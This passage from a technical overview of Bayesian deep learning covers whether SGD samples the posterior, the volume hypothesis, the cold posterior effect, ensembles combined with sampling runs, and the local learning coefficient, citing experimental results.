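The outputs may have nearly the right distribution even if the weights don't. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing functions instead of weights. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the standard name for minibatch training. On two-class classification tasks, they represented each trained network by the list of labels it gave to a fixed set of test inputs. For each setting, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random initial weights, stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each list appeared. They used a Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel for the posterior probabilities.

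The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included images and film reviews. They also agreed when Adam or one of three related optimisers replaced SGD. Among the functions that fit the training data, posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. A tiny fraction of these functions, which were simple and had low test error, had most of the probability, and ordinary training mostly found the same ones. Changing the batch size altered the frequencies under Adam, but changing the learning rate could compensate. This may be because a larger batch lowers C, and a larger η restores the effective temperature.

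The agreement covers only the most probable functions, because a function with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ won't appear in a million runs. Mingard and colleagues also chose wide layers so that the Gaussian process would be a good approximation. The kernels of such wide networks change little during training, so the experiment doesn't test the posterior of networks that learn features. It also compares class labels, which are coarser than the average outputs that the theory predicts. The researchers call the posterior the first-order determinant of what training finds, with second-order differences that depend on the training settings.

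### The volume hypothesis

The posterior favours functions that many weight settings compute. According to the volume hypothesis, ordinary training favours them too, and networks generalize mainly because good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones. The differences in volume can be enormous in high dimensions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a minimum twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume. For a network with 3,400 weights, that is a factor of about 10¹⁰²³. The same paper warns that flatter minima could still exist that gradient descent never finds, because many small minima together can have more volume than a few large ones.

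Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish the strong form of the hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, from weaker ones. They consider the strong form "likely false for real-world neural networks" because even Langevin training would take unrealistically long to reach the posterior of a large network, and because ordinary training gets the distribution wrong at small scales. For example, suppose gradient descent without noise starts from Gaussian weights of variance 1 in a bowl whose curvature is 1 in one direction and 10 in another. After one unit of training time, the variances in the two directions differ by a factor of 66 million, compared with a factor of 10 in the Gibbs distribution.

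They find a weaker version more plausible, in which training reaches each basin in proportion to its prior volume but gets the distribution inside the basin wrong. To test predictions of this kind, they measured the volume around trained networks:

1. Start at a trained network and choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move along it until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a threshold, an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01.
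3. Repeat for many directions and average r^N, where r is the distance reached and N the number of weights.

Since N is in the millions, the few directions in which the neighbourhood extends unusually far determine the average. Plain random sampling almost always misses them, which makes the estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often, using curvature estimates that Adam already stores, and correct for the uneven sampling. They also weight each point by the Gaussian used to initialize the weights, so the result is the probability that a random initialization lands in that neighbourhood.

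For a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000. The experiments also included an image network with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" copy trained with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on held-out images. The poisoned copy still fitted its training data, but it generalized worse than the normal network and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for about the first 30,000 steps, and fell below it only when the copy's errors on new images began to diverge. Volume tended to shrink during training in both the language model and the image network.

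These results fit the volume hypothesis, but they don't show that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume. Showing that would require measuring how often training reaches each neighbourhood. The method also mostly underestimates the volumes, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know by how much.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared SGD with random sampling more directly. Drawing random weights until a network makes no training errors gives an exact sample from a posterior whose likelihood is one for a perfect fit and zero otherwise. Peleg and Hein (2024) had sampled networks this way with at most 32 training examples and found that they generalized worse than networks trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues had used simulation methods from molecular physics on larger datasets and found that typical low-loss networks generalized about as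 well as SGD-trained networks, or better.

To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm proposes flipping a few weights at a time and accepts the change with probability min(1, g_old/g_new), where g_old and g_new are the current estimates of g at the accuracies before and after the flip. After every step, it raises the estimate for the current pair (A, Q), which makes it less likely to return to pairs it has visited often. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

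They ran it on three convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, using 30, 300 or 600 training images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Among the networks with no training errors, the counts fell off steeply on both sides of one test accuracy, so a random draw would almost certainly land near it. SGD reached a higher accuracy, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This would reconcile the earlier findings, because the choice of optimiser would matter most with few examples and the architecture's volumes would matter more with more data. But 600 images and two-valued weights are far from ordinary practice, so the trend may not hold for large networks and datasets.

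### The cold posterior effect

If the prior and the output noise are correct, no prediction has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean. In 2020, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* reported that deep networks often predicted better at temperatures below the Bayesian value, which is known as the cold posterior effect. At the Bayesian value, they could do worse than networks trained by SGD.

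In these studies, the Bayesian temperature is 1. For a summed squared error and a chosen output noise σ², their temperature equals T/(2σ²), where T is the temperature as defined here. Lowering T at a fixed weight decay narrows the prior and the output noise together, which leaves the one-weight model's mean output unchanged. In the two-weight model with y = 1, lowering T from 0.4 to 0.04 raises the mean output from 0.41 to about 0.48, close to the 0.50 of noiseless training.

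For squared error, a cooled posterior is an exact Bayesian posterior with a narrower prior and less label noise. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) shows that, more generally, cooled posteriors correspond to other choices of prior and likelihood. The formulas for the average outputs hold at every T, so the cold posterior effect is not evidence against them. It shows that the T implied by a researcher's first choice of prior and noise is often not the one that predicts best.

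Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the effect in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*. They tuned their minibatch sampler so that the samples had the intended temperature, whereas many studies tune for predictive accuracy. They chose the temperature by fitting it together with the weights in one SGD run. The results below are averages over five repetitions.

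| Task | SGD | Posterior at the Bayesian temperature | Posterior at the fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 99.05% | 99.28% | 99.38% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 84.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, accuracy | 91.9% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Concrete strength, squared error (× 10⁻³) | 106 | 75 | 82 |
| Building energy use, squared error (× 10⁻³) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

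Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Without it, the posterior at the Bayesian temperature was 4.2 percentage points more accurate than SGD on CIFAR-10, and cooling added 0.8 points. With augmentation, the posterior was 3.5 points less accurate than SGD, and cooling added 4.4 points. On the concrete data, the fitted temperature performed slightly worse than the Bayesian one. Part of the posterior's advantage over SGD presumably comes from averaging, because each posterior prediction combines 30 or 100 sampled networks.

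### Explanations for the effect

A poor sampler could produce a cold posterior effect by itself. In 2021, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* used long runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the full-batch method with momentum and an accept-or-reject test that Neal had used on small networks. With this more accurate sampler, the effect disappeared on images without augmentation, and the paper attributed the effect largely to augmentation. Augmentation isn't the whole explanation, because Ng and colleagues found a mild effect without it in a similar set-up. They also cite experiments in which the effect persisted after the likelihood was adapted to augmented data.

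The effect also appears without data augmentation. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future reward of each possible action. On four simplified Atari games, with 50 random seeds each, lower temperatures clearly gave better scores, even on the game they had used to tune the settings at the Bayesian temperature. At a temperature of zero, the method reduces to ordinary regularized training.

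One likely cause is that the model assumes too much label noise. The creators of image datasets tend to discard ambiguous pictures, so almost all the labels are correct. A likelihood that allows for frequent errors then gives the data too little weight, and a lower T corrects this. According to Zhang's analysis, a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits both the training data and new data worse than it could.

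The one-weight model underfits at T = 0.4. Cooling the prior and the likelihood together doesn't help, but cooling only the likelihood, by lowering γ along with T, brings the model's mean output close to the label.

The prior is the other possible cause. Van der Vaart and colleagues trained Q-networks on 18 tasks and found more very large and very small hidden weights than a Gaussian would produce. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted better, and using it as the prior improved the scores. A prior learned from weights trained on other tasks did better than both. The likelihood remained a problem because the prediction errors followed neither of the two distributions researchers usually assume.

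In supervised learning, the evidence for better priors is weaker. According to Ng and colleagues, a large study by Fortuin and colleagues (2022) found that heavy-tailed priors made the Bayesian temperature optimal for accuracy, but that cooled posteriors with Gaussian priors tended to predict even better.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares the influence of the prior with that of the approximation method. It combines Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors with seven approximate methods, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The networks were trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without augmentation and with three seeds per setting. Two of the methods fit an independent Gaussian to every weight, and one fits a Gaussian around a trained solution. The other four train a group of networks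 together and push them apart, either in their weights or in their outputs.

For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves of the four priors largely overlapped, but the methods differed strongly. The methods that fit Gaussians had a pronounced cold posterior effect, and the two with independent Gaussians had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures. The accuracy of the groups of networks depended less on temperature and often matched or exceeded that of SGD.

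These results concern practical approximations, since none of the seven methods runs Langevin dynamics to equilibrium. A method that spreads the weights too widely benefits from cooling even if cooling the exact posterior would not help. Cheng and colleagues also kept the width of each prior fixed, so their experiment tests the shape of the prior more than its scale, which weight decay controls in the training rule.

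### Starting samplers from trained networks

Since full equilibrium is out of reach for most networks, practitioners often train several networks in the ordinary way and start a short sampling run from each. The method of Sommer and colleagues runs 60,000 steps from each trained network and discards the first 50,000. They compared it with a deep ensemble, which averages the trained networks without further sampling:

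| Data and network | One trained network | One sampling run | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of sampling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7,452 weights | 91.6% | 93.9% | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 7,452 weights | 74.2% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 61,706 weights | 89.0% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Film reviews, 106,190 weights | 78.6% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.8% |

For the two small convolutional networks, averaging over separate networks helped more than sampling around each one. For the larger one, a single sampling run was about as accurate as the whole ensemble. On film reviews, neither averaging nor sampling made much difference. In a regression on protein data, training the ensemble took 12 minutes and sampling took another 20, compared with 153 minutes for an older sampler. The typical error fell from 0.742 to 0.702.

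Short runs can't move between distant valleys, so the ensemble weights each valley by how often the optimiser found it. This is harmless in the two-weight model, because the two valleys contain the same functions. In general, the average equals the posterior mean only if ordinary training finds each basin with about its posterior probability, which is the weaker form of the volume hypothesis. Better accuracy doesn't establish whether that condition holds.

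Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured the gains in larger models. Their networks, with about 1.5 to 9 million weights, learn from millions of artificial tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. The team tested deep ensembles of eight networks, or four at the largest size, on 30 real classification datasets and scored them by the log probability they assigned to the correct labels.

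With up to 1,000 training rows, which was within the range the models had been trained for, deep ensembles improved on their average member by 1.7% to 3.1%. Sampling runs started from every member added another 0.07% to 0.37%. With up to 10,000 rows, the ensembles gained 1.8% to 2.8%, and sampling added at most 0.42%. A second sampler gave no reliable gain, even after an extensive search for good settings. Most of the benefit came from averaging separate training runs, which needs no sampler or choice of temperature.

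Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, use a population of networks instead of independent runs. Their method moves the networks with minibatch gradients and momentum, weights each by how well it fits the data, and occasionally copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. With the full likelihood, a single network ended up with nearly all the weight. They therefore raise the likelihood to the power 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, which is equivalent to using the mean loss instead of the sum. They call this a cold posterior, but it is a warm one, because it weakens the influence of the data relative to the prior. They report better image classification than SGD and deep ensembles, but acknowledge that the method no longer samples the original posterior.

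### Sampling around one solution of a large model

For a large model, researchers sometimes run Langevin dynamics around a single trained solution w\*, with an extra pull towards w\* to keep the run nearby. If this pull adds (κ/2)‖w − w\*‖² to the energy, the run samples the Gibbs distribution of the modified energy. The network's output, averaged over the run, is then the mean prediction of a local posterior, which may not be close to the mean over all solutions.

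People often use such runs to measure how tightly the data constrain the network. Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient λ for this, building on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than c shrinks like c^λ as c goes to zero. If the loss curves upwards in all N directions, λ is N/2.

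Without weight decay, the one-weight model has λ = ½, because the weights with (1 − w)² < c fill an interval of length 2√c. The two-weight model with y = 1 also has λ = ½ near its solutions, because the weights with (1 − uv)² < c form a strip along the curve uv = 1, and only the width of the strip shrinks as √c. At least in simple cases such as these, λ is half the number of directions that the data constrain.

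Langevin dynamics can measure λ because the loss itself fluctuates. If the volume grows like c^λ, the density of the excess loss c under the Gibbs distribution is proportional to c^(λ−1)·exp(−c/T), and its average is

⟨L⟩ − L(w\*) = λT.

Dividing the average excess loss by the temperature gives λ, provided T is low enough for the run to stay where the power law holds. Researchers have used λ to track the complexity of whole networks and of parts such as attention heads. Sampling takes many passes through the data to equilibrate. Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate needs only a few sampled directions, but it gave an exponent of N/2, which other studies treat as an upper limit that real networks don't reach. Scherlis and Belrose suspect this happened either because they measured changes in the predictions instead of the loss, or because the Gaussian weighting cuts off the flat directions.

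The coefficient also appears in a formula for the effect of temperature on predictions. Ng and colleagues take it from singular learning theory. With n training examples, the expected log loss of the posterior's predictions on new data exceeds the best loss the model can reach by approximately

[T(λ − ν) + ν]/n,

where T is 1 at the Bayesian value and ν measures how much the fit to each example fluctuates under the posterior. In a classical model with the correct likelihood, λ and ν both equal half the number of weights, so T cancels and cooling has no effect to this order. In neural networks, λ and ν can differ, and ν itself changes with T. The best temperature then depends on the network and the data. Estimating λ and ν requires sampling at several temperatures, so it takes as much work as trying out each temperature directly.
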